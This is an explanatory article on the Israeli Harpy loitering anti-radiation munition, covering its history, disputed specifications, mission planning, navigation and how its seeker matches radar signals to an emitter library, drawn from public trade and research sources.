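# How the IAI Harpy selects and attacks radar targets without an operator

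## What is the Harpy, and what was it built to do?

The Harpy is an Israeli weapon built to find and attack radars. It is a loitering munition, an expendable aircraft that carries a warhead and can wait over an area before flying into its target. The state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Harpy and, by most accounts, first tested it in 1989. Several air forces have bought it. A crew launches the Harpy from a truck towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there, detects radar signals and compares them with a stored list of radar characteristics, called its emitter library. When a signal matches an entry, the Harpy dives on the transmitter without an operator choosing that particular radar.

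The Harpy is therefore also an anti-radiation weapon, which homes on the radio waves a radar transmits. ("Radiation" here does not mean radioactivity.) It is designed to wait, sometimes for hours, because of how radars work and how their crews try to protect them.

### Why a radar gives itself away

A radar sends out short pulses of radio energy and detects their echoes. Each pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, c, so an echo that returns after a time t comes from an object at distance R = ct/2. For example, an echo that returns after one millisecond comes from about 150 kilometres away. The direction of the antenna when the echo arrives gives the object's bearing.

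The pulse has to be strong because so little of it returns. It spreads out on the way to the aircraft, weakening with the square of the distance, and the small part that bounces off spreads out again on the way back. The echo therefore weakens with the fourth power of the distance, so at twice the distance it is sixteen times fainter. A receiver that only listens picks up the pulse after a one-way trip, so doubling the distance makes the signal only four times fainter. This often lets a good receiver detect a radar from farther away than the radar can detect it. The receiver transmits nothing, and with suitable antennas it can work out the direction of the source. The Harpy does this with its seeker, the receiver and processor in its nose.

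Surface-to-air missile batteries depend on radar. A search radar finds aircraft at long range. A fire-control radar then tracks one of them closely enough to aim a missile and, in many systems, to guide it in flight. Some batteries have backup cameras or take data from radars elsewhere, but a battery with no radar data from any source can detect very little. An attacker can get aircraft past a battery by destroying its radar or frightening the crew into switching it off. Military planners call both suppression of enemy air defences, or SEAD.

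In *Defending the Sky*, a history of Israeli drones, Tovy (2024) estimates that Israel lost about a hundred aircraft to Egyptian and Syrian air defences in the 1973 war. On the war's second day, the Israeli air force attacked the Syrian missile batteries, hit two of them and lost six Phantom jets. It missed the mobile batteries because its information on their positions was out of date. Israel also flew drones as decoys, partly to make Syrian crews think they were under attack and turn off their radars to escape anti-radiation missiles. Israel was much better prepared in Lebanon in 1982. Before its successful strike on the Syrian batteries in the Beqaa Valley, drones had located them and recorded the frequencies and signatures of their radars. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces the Harpy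 to the experience of that campaign.

Existing anti-radiation missiles could not wait overhead for a radar to switch on. The American HARM, for example, is fast but stays in the air for minutes at most, so a radar crew that suspects a launch can go silent until the danger has passed. Crews now do this routinely. Breaking Defense's *Palladyne AI partners with IAI to bring Israeli Harpy, Harop drones* (2026) describes the usual tactic as switching on just long enough to get a fix on an aircraft and then switching off again. This tactic is much riskier against a munition already overhead, because its seeker may pick up any transmission. The only sure protection is to stay silent for as long as the munition can fly, and a battery that is silent for hours is suppressed even if the munition never attacks.

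Waiting also helps when nobody knows where the targets are, which was the problem in 1973. An unnamed IAI official quoted in Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems* said the company already had missiles that needed no guidance after launch, but that they were of little use when operators were unsure where the targets were. The official gave this as the reason for the whole product line.

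Ben Wolff, who heads the company that now markets the Harpy in the United States, told Breaking Defense that nobody else has perfected the detection of intermittent radars on an aircraft of this size. But he is selling the weapon, and neither he nor IAI has published how many seconds a radar must transmit for the Harpy to exploit the signal.

### The system and its relatives

The fullest account of the original version is Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, an undated trade report that covers events up to October 2005. A battery has three trucks with 18 launchers each, so it can launch 54 munitions in one coordinated attack. It also has a ground control station and a support element. Each munition sits in a sealed canister that also serves as its launcher, and the crew can fuel, drain and test the munition without taking it out. A rocket launches the munition. The wings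 then unfold and a piston engine with a rear propeller takes over, according to The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022). IAI now also offers launchers for ships.

Three later weapons share the name or the design. In February 2016 IAI unveiled the Harpy NG, for "new generation", at the Singapore Airshow. It uses the airframe of the Harop, a sister weapon that carries a camera in place of the radar seeker. The Harpy NG's new seeker covers much lower frequencies, which lets it counter a wider range of modern air defence radars, according to AIN's *New Loitering Munitions Feature Growing IAI Portfolio* (2016). The Mini Harpy is a much smaller electric aircraft with both a radar seeker and a camera.

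The table uses IAI's figures where the company publishes them. The rest come mainly from the trade press and two research catalogues, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) and *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (Gettinger, 2023).

| Version | First tested or shown | Seeker | Who picks the target | Weight | Warhead | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
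| Harpy | 1989 | Radar signals | The munition | about 135 kg | 15–32 kg | about 6 hours (some sources: 9) |
| Harpy NG | 2016 | Radar signals, wider band | The munition (SIPRI also lists an operator mode) | 160 kg | 15–16 kg | 9 hours (one source: 6) |
| Harop | 2009 | Daylight and infrared camera | An operator, over a data link | 135 kg | 15–23 kg | 9 hours |
| Mini Harpy | 2019 | Both | The munition or an operator | 50 kg | 7 kg | 1 hour |

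Writers often confuse the Harpy and the Harop. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) says the Harpy has video cameras that let an operator steer it onto a silent target, but that describes the Harop. SIPRI credits the Harop with its own radar-hunting mode, but IAI's current brochure, *HAROP* (2025), lists only a camera seeker, and the manufacturer is the better authority on what is inside the weapon.

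The weapon IAI now sells as the Harpy is probably the Harpy NG, although the company does not say so explicitly. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) drops "NG" from the name but advertises wide frequency coverage, longer range and extended loitering, the improvements IAI announced for the NG in 2016.

### Figures that disagree

That change of name would explain the largest conflict in the published figures, which concerns endurance. Watts and Bode give the Harpy nine hours, citing IAI's web page of the time. Gettinger gives nine hours for both the original and the NG. StrategyPage gives six hours for the original and nine for the NG, while Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016) gives only about six for the NG. IAI presented the NG as the version that loiters longer, so the two are unlikely to have the same endurance. Most plausibly, the original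 can fly for about six hours and the current NG for up to nine, though the nine-hour figure rests on the manufacturer's word.

The preferable figure for the Harpy's range is 200 kilometres, because it comes from IAI, through both Watts and Bode and the officials who spoke to Vayu Aerospace. Gettinger gives 150 kilometres for the original Harpy. A comparison table on the website of Palladyne AI, Wolff's company, lists "200–1,000 km" for both the Harpy and the Harop. The lower and upper figures may measure different things. The Aviationist ties the Harop's 200 kilometres to the reach of its data link. At 185 kilometres an hour, the speed StrategyPage gives, an aircraft covers about 1,100 kilometres in six hours, so the upper figure could be the distance the fuel allows with almost no time left to search. This is an inference, as Palladyne AI does not explain the figures.

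The warhead's weight is the least certain specification. Defense Update reported in 2016 that the NG kept the original's 15-kilogram warhead. Gettinger lists 32 kilograms for the original and 16 for the NG, but under the heading "payload", which may include more than the explosive charge. StrategyPage gives 23 kilograms, but Flight International's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* gives the same weight for the Harop's warhead, so StrategyPage's figure may be another mix-up. Palladyne AI gives 16 to 32 kilograms. IAI's current brochure has no figure that would settle the question, so the table above gives the full range.

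Published weights for the original Harpy range from 114 to 144 kilograms. The table uses 135 kilograms, which both Defense Update and Flight International give. Defense Update lists a length of 2.1 metres and a wingspan of 2.7 metres, but some reference works reverse these two numbers. Gettinger gives the same length but a wingspan of 2.4 metres, close to the 2.41 metres in Watts and Bode. The 2.4-metre figure is safer. Top speed is given as either 185 kilometres an hour or, in The Aviationist, 225 knots, which is more than twice as fast. The lower figure may be for level flight and the higher one for the dive.

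Even IAI's own documents disagree about the Mini Harpy's endurance. The brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) gives one hour, while IAI's product page gives "at least 80 minutes". Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* gave 120 minutes at the launch in 2019. The table uses the figure from the dated brochure. None of these discrepancies changes how the weapons work, but they make estimates of how large an area a Harpy could threaten, and for how long, uncertain.

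### Who has it, and the American agreement

Watts and Bode list five users of the Harpy: Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey. Defense Update adds Chile. China bought its Harpys in the 1990s and sent them back to Israel for work in 2004. The Pentagon accused Israel of helping to modernise a Chinese weapon in breach of its agreements with Washington. Israel returned the Harpys to China in 2005, reportedly without the upgrade.

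The Harpy's use in combat is harder to establish than its ownership. IAI advertises "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" but gives no date, place or target. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Aerospace Industries, Palladyne AI to team up* reports recent battlefield use by Azerbaijan and India but does not distinguish the Harpy from the Harop. Azerbaijan's documented strikes, in 2016 and 2020, used the Harop.

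The United States is the newest prospective customer. On 8 June 2026 IAI and Palladyne AI (2026), a technology company based in Salt Lake City, announced that Palladyne will manufacture and market the Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy for the US Department of War, with exclusive American rights. Palladyne will adapt the weapons to American requirements and make components and subsystems in the United States, while IAI will supply engineering support and key subsystems. The companies announced no order, price or delivery date.

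Wolff told Breaking Defense that the first goal was a US Army competition for a munition that can reach air defence systems more than 100 kilometres away. The Army expected to award a prototype contract worth $100 million to $200 million in October 2026. It had not asked for radar homing, which Palladyne planned to offer as an extra. The company also wants to add its SwarmOS software, which would let the munitions share sensor data with one another and with other aircraft and vehicles. An American Harpy could therefore behave differently from the Israeli one described in the literature.

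### What the public evidence consists of

IAI has published no manual, test results or software for the Harpy, and the contents of its emitter library are secret. Public knowledge of the weapon comes from the manufacturer's sales material, trade journalism and surveys by researchers.

The sales material is trustworthy on the weapon's purpose and type of seeker, since a company has little to gain from falsely telling air forces that a munition chooses its own targets. Its performance claims are advertising, and some are careless. In October 2025, IAI claimed "over 40 Years of field operational experience" for the Harpy, which would put the weapon in service by 1985, four years before its first test. Perhaps the company was counting from the start of its work on loitering munitions.

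Trade reports provide most of the concrete detail, such as the 18 launchers on a truck, and are good sources for dates and buyers. Their figures, including those for the warhead, need to be checked against one another, and some reports rely heavily on the manufacturer. The Aviationist, for example, thanked IAI for help with its article and was careful to leave out sensitive information.

The research surveys are the most explicit about the limits of their evidence. Watts and Bode describe their entries as indicative and note that they have neither used these weapons nor seen them tested. A companion study, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), adds that it remains unclear whether any military has fielded the Harpy in its autonomous mode. But the surveys rely on the same brochures and articles as other sources. Watts and Bode cite IAI and The Aviationist for how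 the Harpy finds its targets, and SIPRI cites Defense Update and Israeli news sites. When they all describe a munition that listens for radar signals, compares them with a library and dives at the source, they may be repeating one original account from IAI. That account is plausible because it fits the physics and IAI has stood by it to customers for decades, but it doesn't specify how closely a signal must match the library before the Harpy attacks.

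Official secrecy has also made the combat record less complete. Tovy notes that until 2022, Israel's military censors barred the country's media from reporting that its air force used unmanned aircraft to attack. A Harpy strike that went wrong before then could easily have gone unreported in the Israeli press.

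## What is fixed before launch, and how does the Harpy fly its search?

Nobody chooses the Harpy's specific target during the flight, so the crew must decide before launch where it will search, what it may attack and what it should do if it finds nothing. According to Defense Update, the crew does this in the battery's ground control centre, planning the mission and then programming and testing each munition individually. SIPRI describes a similar process for loitering weapons that select their own targets, in which people set the loitering time, geographical area and category of target beforehand.

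### The plan

The main choice before launch is the search area, over which the munition will patrol and look for radars. The Aviationist calls this area a "killbox", in which a loitering munition may find several targets and attack a suitable one. To enter a search area and load an emitter library, a crew needs some idea of where the enemy keeps its air defences and which radars it uses. The crew does not need the coordinates of a particular radar, and IAI advertises that it can launch the Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location. Vayu Aerospace's claim that neither the Harpy nor the Harop depends on outside intelligence at all cannot be literally true.

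The crew also enters waypoints, coordinates that the autopilot steers towards in turn. Defense Update writes that the munition flies to a patrol area "predefined by a set of navigational waypoints". This could mean that the waypoints mark the corners of an area, or only that they form a route the munition repeats. If they are only a route, the munition's computer may have no stored boundary to check a radar's position against, which matters when the seeker picks up a signal from farther away.

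Timing depends on the mission's purpose. According to Defense Update, a Harpy mission can stand alone or be coordinated with other aircraft, crewed or uncrewed. It can aim for continuous operations over an area or support a strike within a limited period. IAI describes the result as a safe corridor inside enemy airspace. If aircraft will use that corridor at 4:00 a.m. and the munitions need 1 hour 40 minutes to get there, the crew has to launch them before 2:20 a.m.

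Defense Update says that the Harpy ranks threats after comparing their signals with its library, but does not say who sets the order of attack. Presumably the crew or the people who prepare the library do so before launch, since the article describes no way to instruct the munition afterwards. They might, for instance, rank fire-control radars above search radars. ARMSNET's *Harpy Israeli Loitering Munition Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)*, an entry in an online database to which readers can suggest edits, says that the ASN-301, a Chinese copy of the Harpy, can target up to eight preset radars. This figure hints at how long the Harpy's list might be, but it is weak evidence even for the Chinese copy and weaker for the Harpy itself.

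In 2016 the Israeli news site Ynetnews reported that an operator could program the Harpy NG in advance with multiple attack scenarios, so that if its primary target is not there, it attacks a secondary target or crashes in a predetermined area. Watts and Bode repeat this, but they cite Ynetnews, so the claim rests on a single news report.

A weapon that only receives signals cannot easily tell whether a radar has driven away or is switched off, because it detects nothing in either case. The plan must therefore contain some rule for giving up on the primary target, perhaps a time limit or a minimum amount of fuel, but IAI has not published one. Ynetnews also does not explain what a secondary target is. It could be another type of radar, which the Harpy would still have to detect, or a fixed position on the map, which the Harpy could attack even if nothing there was transmitting. The first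 reading fits the rest of the literature better, because the standard accounts of a Harpy attack have the munition homing on a signal.

Defense Update reports that a Harpy that finds no radar self-destructs over a designated area. The plan must also include this area, which has to be somewhere the munition can still reach at the end of its patrol and presumably away from people. The farther it is from the search area, the less time the munition has to search.

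None of these accounts describes the crew changing a standard Harpy's plan after launch. The aviation news site FlightGlobal reported that IAI was developing a version with a data link that would let ground forces allocate targets and send continuous updates, which suggests that the version then in service could not receive such updates. Newer versions may differ, since SIPRI lists an operator mode for the NG. Without such a link, a munition at the end of a nine-hour flight is acting on information more than nine hours old, and mobile radars can enter or leave the area in that time.

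### From the canister to the search area

Just before launch, the crew checks the seeker with a radar simulator, according to Defense Update. The simulator produces signals like those of a real radar, so the crew can see whether the seeker responds. The munition also runs periodic built-in tests for faults while it sits in its canister. A successful test shows that the receiver and processor work on a known signal, but not that the library is accurate or that every matching radar in the search area belongs to the enemy.

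After its rocket launch, the Harpy follows its waypoints on its own. The Aviationist lists its maximum altitude as 15,000 feet (about 4,570 metres).

Public sources don't specify whether the Harpy's seeker is off on the way to the search area, whether it is on while the software ignores its detections, or whether the crew can choose. FlightGlobal, The Aviationist and Watts and Bode all describe the search as starting once the munition reaches the area. That would make sense, because a Harpy launched from behind its own side's lines may first fly past friendly radars.

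### How long it can search

Ynetnews reported that the Harpy NG can stay in the air for about nine hours at an average speed of 120 kilometres an hour. It can therefore fly

9 hours × 120 km/h = 1,080 km.

Since the munition does not return, it can use all of that distance for the outward flight, the patrol and the final attack. It takes an hour and forty minutes to reach a search area 200 kilometres away, which leaves seven hours and twenty minutes, or 880 kilometres of flying, for the patrol. The table shows the same calculation for other distances and for the six-hour loitering time that Defense Update gave for the same weapon, which is cautiously treated here as the total flight time.

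| Distance to search area | Transit at 120 km/h | Patrol time, 9-hour flight | Patrol time, 6-hour flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 50 min | 8 h 10 min | 5 h 10 min |
| 200 km | 1 h 40 min | 7 h 20 min | 4 h 20 min |
| 400 km | 3 h 20 min | 5 h 40 min | 2 h 40 min |

Wind can change these numbers noticeably because the aircraft is slow. A steady headwind of 30 kilometres an hour would make the 200-kilometre transit take about two hours and thirteen minutes. The flight to a self-destruct area would also reduce the patrol time.

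Ynetnews wrote that the NG could stay in the air 40 per cent longer than the original Harpy. Dividing the NG's nine hours by 1.4 gives about 6.4 hours, which supports the estimate of roughly six hours for the original. In a report on South Korea's purchase of 100 Harpys, FlightGlobal said the munition could loiter for two hours at around 400 kilometres from its launch point. If the original also cruised at about 120 kilometres an hour, that mission would last five hours and twenty minutes, which is reasonably close to the six-hour estimate.

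It also adds to the evidence that the official range of 200 kilometres is not a fuel limit. Yang's *Developing Drones That Self-Destruct to Detect North Korean Radar* also gives South Korea's Harpys an operating radius of 400 to 500 kilometres. A crew could apparently send the munition at least twice the official range, leaving it less time to patrol.

### The patrol pattern

The exact patrol pattern is not public. The Aviationist says the munitions "orbit" while they search, and FlightGlobal refers to a "loitering pattern". Either term could describe a circle, an oval with two long straight sides, or parallel legs that cover the area. The crew may be able to choose among several patterns.

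Defense Update says the seeker searches constantly both along and across the flight track, so it covers the sides as well as the area ahead. The article does not say how far to the sides it searches, or whether it can detect a radar behind the munition. If it cannot, the munition's turns matter, because they point the seeker back towards ground it has already passed.

Suppose the search area is a square 50 kilometres on each side and the munition follows its edge. One circuit is 200 kilometres and takes an hour and forty minutes, so the NG in the earlier example could complete a little over four circuits. No point in the square is ever more than about 71 kilometres from the munition. A seeker with a range of 100 kilometres could detect a radar anywhere in the square from any point on the route, provided it was facing the right way. A seeker with a range of 25 kilometres would miss a radar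 that transmitted for one minute on the far side of the square.

ARMSNET gives the ASN-301's radar search range as 25 kilometres. No comparable figure exists for the Harpy, but its sellers stress that it can detect radars that transmit only briefly. That would require either a detection range that is long relative to the search area or several munitions spread across that area.

### What the seeker can receive from outside the area

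There is an upper limit on how far away the seeker could detect a radar on the ground. Radar signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth eventually blocks them. For a receiver at height h, the distance to the radio horizon is approximately

d = √(2Rh).

R is the radius of the Earth, but engineers normally use about 8,500 kilometres instead of the true 6,371 because the atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, so they reach somewhat beyond the visible horizon. With h at 4.57 kilometres, d is about 280 kilometres. A radar antenna on a ten-metre mast adds another 13 kilometres. From three kilometres, the maximum altitude Yang gives for South Korea's older Harpys, the horizon is about 226 kilometres away.

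A circle with a radius of 280 kilometres has roughly the same area as the United Kingdom. The 50-kilometre square in the example is about one hundredth of that.

The seeker's range will often be much shorter than the horizon allows. Hills block signals, weak radars fade into the background noise, and most radars concentrate their energy in a narrow beam that may be pointing elsewhere. The munition may also patrol below 15,000 feet. Ynetnews gives that figure as its flying altitude, but The Aviationist lists it as a maximum. Still, a seeker with a range of only 25 kilometres could detect radars up to 25 kilometres outside the search area when the munition flew along the area's edge.

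The preset area limits where the Harpy flies, but not necessarily which radars it can detect. To attack only radars inside the area, the munition would need a way to tell when a radar is outside it.

A passive receiver has difficulty locating a radar because a single measurement gives the radar's direction but not its distance, so the radar could be anywhere along a line. The standard solution is to measure the direction again from another place and find where the two lines cross. At 120 kilometres an hour, the Harpy needs five minutes to fly ten kilometres. Over that distance, the direction of a radar that began 50 kilometres off to one side changes by about 11 degrees, compared with about 6 degrees for a radar that began 100 kilometres away. A good receiver could tell these apart, but only if the radar was still transmitting after five minutes or had switched on again. The radars that customers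 buy the Harpy to attack often transmit for much less time.

Quicker ways of estimating the distance are less accurate. The seeker could use the radar's angle below the horizontal, but from 15,000 feet that angle is about 3 degrees for a radar 100 kilometres away and a little over 2 degrees for one 150 kilometres away, so a small error in the angle produces a large error in the distance. The seeker could also ignore faint signals on the assumption that they come from far away, but a powerful distant radar can easily seem as strong as a weak one nearby.

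No public source says whether or how the Harpy rejects radars outside its search area. Defense Update's older article says the munition patrols its assigned area and attacks any hostile radar that switches on "in its vicinity", which would allow an attack across the boundary. The 2016 article says the NG engages emitters "in an area of responsibility assigned to it", which suggests that it would not attack outside that area. Neither phrase reads like a technical specification, and the writers may not have had this question in mind. The armed forces that own the Harpy presumably know the answer, but anyone relying on public information has to allow for the possibility that a radar well outside the search area is also at risk.

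### Sending several munitions

The crew also decides how many munitions to launch and when. Ynetnews reports that the Harpy NG has 12 munitions per launcher and three launchers per battery, or 36 in all, compared with 54 for the original. If a battery sent its 36 munitions one at a time to an area 200 kilometres away, each replacing the last, it could in theory keep one overhead for at most 264 hours, or eleven days, provided that each flew for the full nine hours and none failed or found a target. A commander would probably want several in the air together, because each can attack only once, and a lone munition's attack would leave any remaining radars free to transmit.

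Defense Update says that a battery can operate several munitions over one area without their interfering with one another or overlapping. *Harpy lethal UAV*, an entry in Military Periscope's subscription weapons database, makes the same claim in almost the same words. The two probably share an origin, so the second adds little confirmation. Neither explains how the munitions stay apart, but a crew could plan different sectors, altitudes or launch times for them.

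This would prevent collisions, but two Harpys in neighbouring sectors could still attack the same radar if both received its signal and found a match. To avoid this, the crew could give each munition a different list of targets, or the software could confine each one's attacks to its own sector. If the claim about overlapping refers to attacks as well as flight paths, it would be indirect evidence that the Harpy can enforce a geographical boundary, but the wording is too vague to support that conclusion.

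Another solution would be to let the munitions communicate. FlightGlobal wrote that IAI's planned data-link version would let a crew launch a "squadron" of Harpys into one area and keep them informed about potential targets. Palladyne's proposed software for sharing sensor data would serve a similar purpose. Both proposals make more sense if the standard Harpy works alone and any coordination is planned before launch.

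### Navigation, and what happens when it drifts

All of this depends on the munition tracking its own position. In the most specific public statement, Vayu Aerospace reports that the Harpy and Harop families use both internal and external navigation systems and do not depend on just one kind. It does not name the systems, but aircraft of this sort usually combine satellite and inertial navigation.

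A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from external signals sent by GPS or a similar system, known collectively as GNSS. These signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so an enemy can drown them out with a fairly weak transmitter. An enemy can also imitate them to give the receiver a false position, which is called spoofing.

An inertial system needs no outside signal, so jamming cannot interfere with it. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure every turn and change of speed, and a computer adds these up from the known launch point to estimate the current position. Small measurement errors accumulate, and satellite fixes normally correct them. If the satellite signals disappear, the inertial system keeps working, but its error grows.

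IAI claims "immunity to GNSS jamming" for the Harop, whose airframe the Harpy NG shares. Palladyne AI, IAI's American partner, advertises the Harpy for places where satellite navigation is unavailable or contested. Both claims are believable if they mean that the munition can continue its mission under jamming. Neither claim includes a figure for how accurately it would then fly, and a munition immune to jamming may still be vulnerable to spoofing.

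Textbooks commonly say that a good aircraft inertial system drifts about one nautical mile, or 1.85 kilometres, per hour. A munition with that drift and no satellite signals from the start would be about three kilometres off when it reached an area 200 kilometres away, and nearly 17 kilometres off after nine hours. A cheaper system could drift much faster. The Harpy's drift rate is not public, and the munition may correct for drift in ways that IAI has not described.

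The munition would still fly the planned pattern, but in the wrong place. If the 50-kilometre square shifted 17 kilometres east, about a third of the ground it patrolled would lie outside the area the crew had chosen, and an equal strip in the west of that area would go unsearched. If the software rejects radars by their position, the boundary it uses would shift too, because the munition would calculate a radar's position from its own.

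Even if a navigation error of this kind sent the Harpy to search the wrong area, it would probably still hit the radar it attacked, because it homes on the radar's signal in its final dive. According to The Aviationist, an operator periodically checks the Harop's position on the way to its loitering area. That operator might notice such an error, but the article mentions no similar check for the Harpy.

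## How does the Harpy decide that a signal comes from a hostile radar?

Defense Update gives the fullest public account of how the Harpy identifies hostile radars in its search area, though it is only a few lines long. In that account, the seeker acquires a suspicious radar, and the munition compares the signal with a "library of hostile emitters" and ranks the threat. If it verifies the target, it goes into its terminal dive.

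Watts and Bode describe a simpler process, in which the munition searches for radio frequencies specified beforehand and attacks when it finds one. Frequency alone would be a crude test, because radars with different jobs share frequencies. Their wording is probably shorthand for comparing several signal features, which military receivers already did when IAI was developing the Harpy. IAI's current brochure says only that the munition "searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys" enemy radars, without mentioning a library or a comparison.

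Understanding the steps in between requires textbooks on electronic warfare, the military contest over radio signals. USAF Test Pilot School's *Electronic Combat Systems* (1989) reprints a 1987 Air Force manual, which predates the Harpy's first test by two years. *Countermeasures* is a chapter of a US naval textbook that the Federation of American Scientists put online. Neither discusses the Harpy, so they show only how a seeker of this kind normally works, and IAI may have done some things differently.

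The Harpy, a weapon from the 1980s, could do this without an operator partly because a radar signal can be reduced to a few numbers, which even an early computer could compare with a list. A picture of a vehicle is harder to match because it changes with the light, the angle and whatever is parked nearby. In *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, a threat analysis for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Aviram (2025) writes that passive radar seekers detect, identify and track targets with no human involvement, while munitions with cameras still need a person until they have locked on.

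### What the seeker can measure

The Air Force manual lists the features that serve as a radar's "fingerprints". The main ones are:

- frequency, the number of wave cycles per second, which for most of these radars is several billion (gigahertz)
- pulse width, the time each pulse lasts
- pulse repetition interval, the time from the start of one pulse to the start of the next (textbooks often give its inverse, the pulse repetition frequency)
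- scan pattern, the way the antenna moves its beam around the sky

These features follow from a radar's job. A simple radar has to wait for the most distant echoes before it sends another pulse, or it may confuse old echoes with new ones. An interval of one millisecond therefore limits it to about 150 kilometres, the distance from which an echo takes that long to return. Pulse width determines how much detail the radar can make out. If a plain pulse lasts one microsecond (a millionth of a second), the echoes of two aircraft less than 150 metres apart in range will overlap. A military radar and an airport radar that are both designed to cover 150 kilometres may well use similar pulse intervals and widths.

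The scan pattern takes the longest to measure. Suppose a search radar turns once every five seconds and has a beam 1.5 degrees wide. The beam sweeps over the munition for

5 × 1.5/360 = 0.021 seconds.

At one pulse per millisecond, the seeker receives about 21 pulses, enough to measure their frequency, width and interval. It then receives little or nothing for almost five seconds, unless it is sensitive enough to detect the weaker energy that the antenna leaks in other directions. It needs a second sweep to time the antenna's rotation. If the crew switches the radar off after four seconds, the munition must either decide without the rotation time or wait for the radar to come back on.

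Boaz Levy, an IAI executive whom Watts and Bode quote, said the company designed the Mini Harpy to attack fast-moving targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time, presumably radars that transmit only briefly. A signal that brief may make the identification less certain, but IAI has not published how many pulses or sweeps any version of the Harpy needs to identify a radar.

### Separating one radar from another

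Pulses from every radar in range reach the seeker in a single stream. Engineers call separating these pulses deinterleaving. The naval textbook divides the receiver's work into three stages, in which it detects that a signal is present (warning), picks out the signals of interest (sorting) and measures them in detail (analysis).

A typical receiver records each pulse's arrival time, frequency, width, strength and direction. Pulses with the same frequency and direction probably come from the same transmitter, so the processor can group them first and then search each group for a regular rhythm. The hard case is two radars that share both. Suppose one sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds and the other every 700, starting 100 microseconds later. Pulses then arrive at

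0, 100, 800, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,200, 2,900 and 3,000 microseconds.

The gaps between neighbouring pulses are 100, 700, 200, 500, 500, 200, 700 and 100 microseconds, a pattern that matches neither radar. The processor can compare pulses further apart in the list to find one series spaced at 1,000 microseconds and another at 700.

The munition can make errors when sorting pulses, before it compares them with its library. If the receiver misses every other pulse from a weak radar, the interval seems twice as long as it is. Some radars also vary the interval deliberately to resist jamming. A radar that alternates between 900 and 1,100 microseconds sends every second pulse 2,000 microseconds apart, so a simple processor could mistake it for two slower radars. Such errors can hide a hostile radar or make a harmless one resemble an entry in the library.

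According to a 1987 Air Force manual, a well-trained operator is necessary to interpret a radar warning receiver correctly when there are many signals. The Harpy, which IAI was developing at the time, had to work without an operator, but its task was narrower because it could ignore any signal that wasn't on its list.

### What is in the library, and who keeps it current

An emitter library normally stores a range of values for each feature, because radars of the same type differ slightly and every measurement contains some error. An invented entry might specify a frequency of 2.9 to 3.1 gigahertz, a pulse width of 0.9 to 1.1 microseconds, a pulse interval of 980 to 1,020 microseconds and one rotation every 4.5 to 5.5 seconds. A signal that falls within all four ranges is a match. The format of a real Harpy entry and the list of features it contains are secret.

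The entries in such libraries come from recordings of radars in operation. The Air Force manual describes aircraft that fly along a country's borders in peacetime and record the signals they receive. Analysts use measurements of these signals to determine whether a radar is generally used for early warning, measuring height or controlling fire. They then compare the radar with known models and, if it fits none of them, label it new or modified. The results go into databases the manual calls "type files". A Harpy crew presumably loads a selection from files of this kind.

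The crew can do without the radar's position, as IAI advertises, because somebody has already recorded its signal.

That work never ends, because enemies buy new radars and modify old ones. According to the manual, countries run fewer radars in peacetime, for security and cost reasons, so border flights will miss some. A radar may also jump between frequencies to avoid jamming, a technique called frequency agility in the naval textbook. Its entry must then cover all of those frequencies or rely more on other features. The US Air Force has a standing process for updating its equipment, called electronic warfare integrated reprogramming.

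The armed forces that use the Harpy must have some equivalent, perhaps with IAI's help, because South Korea and India, for example, want to attack different radars. How they divide the work with IAI and how often they update the munitions are not public. A munition that has sat in its canister for years may well carry an outdated library.

Even with a perfect library, a match can at best identify the type of radar that is transmitting, not who owns it or what they are using it for. China and India both own Harpys, and both have bought Russia's S-400 air defence system, so an Indian library with an entry for the S-400's radars could match India's own. A surveillance radar that guides airliners in peacetime and supplies data to an air defence network in war may also transmit exactly the same signal in both roles.

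Knowing where a signal comes from would help the Harpy decide whether the radar is hostile. The manual describes automatic systems that store the locations of known radar sites and the features of known radar types, and can check an intercepted signal against both. But these systems need three or more bearings to work out a radar's position, and a slow munition may not get that many from a radar that transmits only briefly.

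### How close does a match have to be?

Whoever writes an entry has to decide how wide to make its ranges, and there is a cost either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pulse intervals of one type of hostile radar average 1,000 microseconds with a standard deviation of 10, counting both real variation and measurement error. The intervals of a harmless type average 1,040 microseconds with a standard deviation of 15. If both follow the usual bell curve, the shares that match the hostile entry are:

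| Range the entry accepts | Hostile radars that match | Harmless radars that match |
|---|---|---|
| 990–1,010 microseconds | 68% | 2% |
| 980–1,020 microseconds | 95% | 9% |
| 970–1,030 microseconds | 99.7% | 25% |

The bottom row includes almost all of the hostile radars missing from the middle row, but it also includes nearly three times as many harmless ones.

Checking a second feature would screen out many more harmless radars. Suppose a test of pulse width passes 95 per cent of hostile radars and 10 per cent of harmless ones, and pulse width varies independently of the interval. With the middle range, about 90 per cent of hostile radars and 0.9 per cent of harmless ones would pass both tests. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because designers choose pulse width and interval together to suit the radar's job. Each extra test also rejects some hostile radars.

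The actual tolerances are unknown, but designers have reason to make them wide. If the Harpy misses a radar, that radar can help shoot down the aircraft the Harpy was supposed to protect, and radars that keep changing their signals are hard to describe narrowly. But the Air Force manual says that a warning receiver will produce many false warnings if it responds too readily to weak signals and noise. The same error in the Harpy may lead to an attack, because there is no pilot to ignore the false warning.

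A library can reduce this problem by including harmless radars too. In the example above, a signal with an interval of 1,025 microseconds would match a library that lists only the hostile type, with the widest range. But that interval is about nine times as likely to come from the harmless type, if the two types are equally common. A processor with entries for both could compare how well each fits and withhold an attack.

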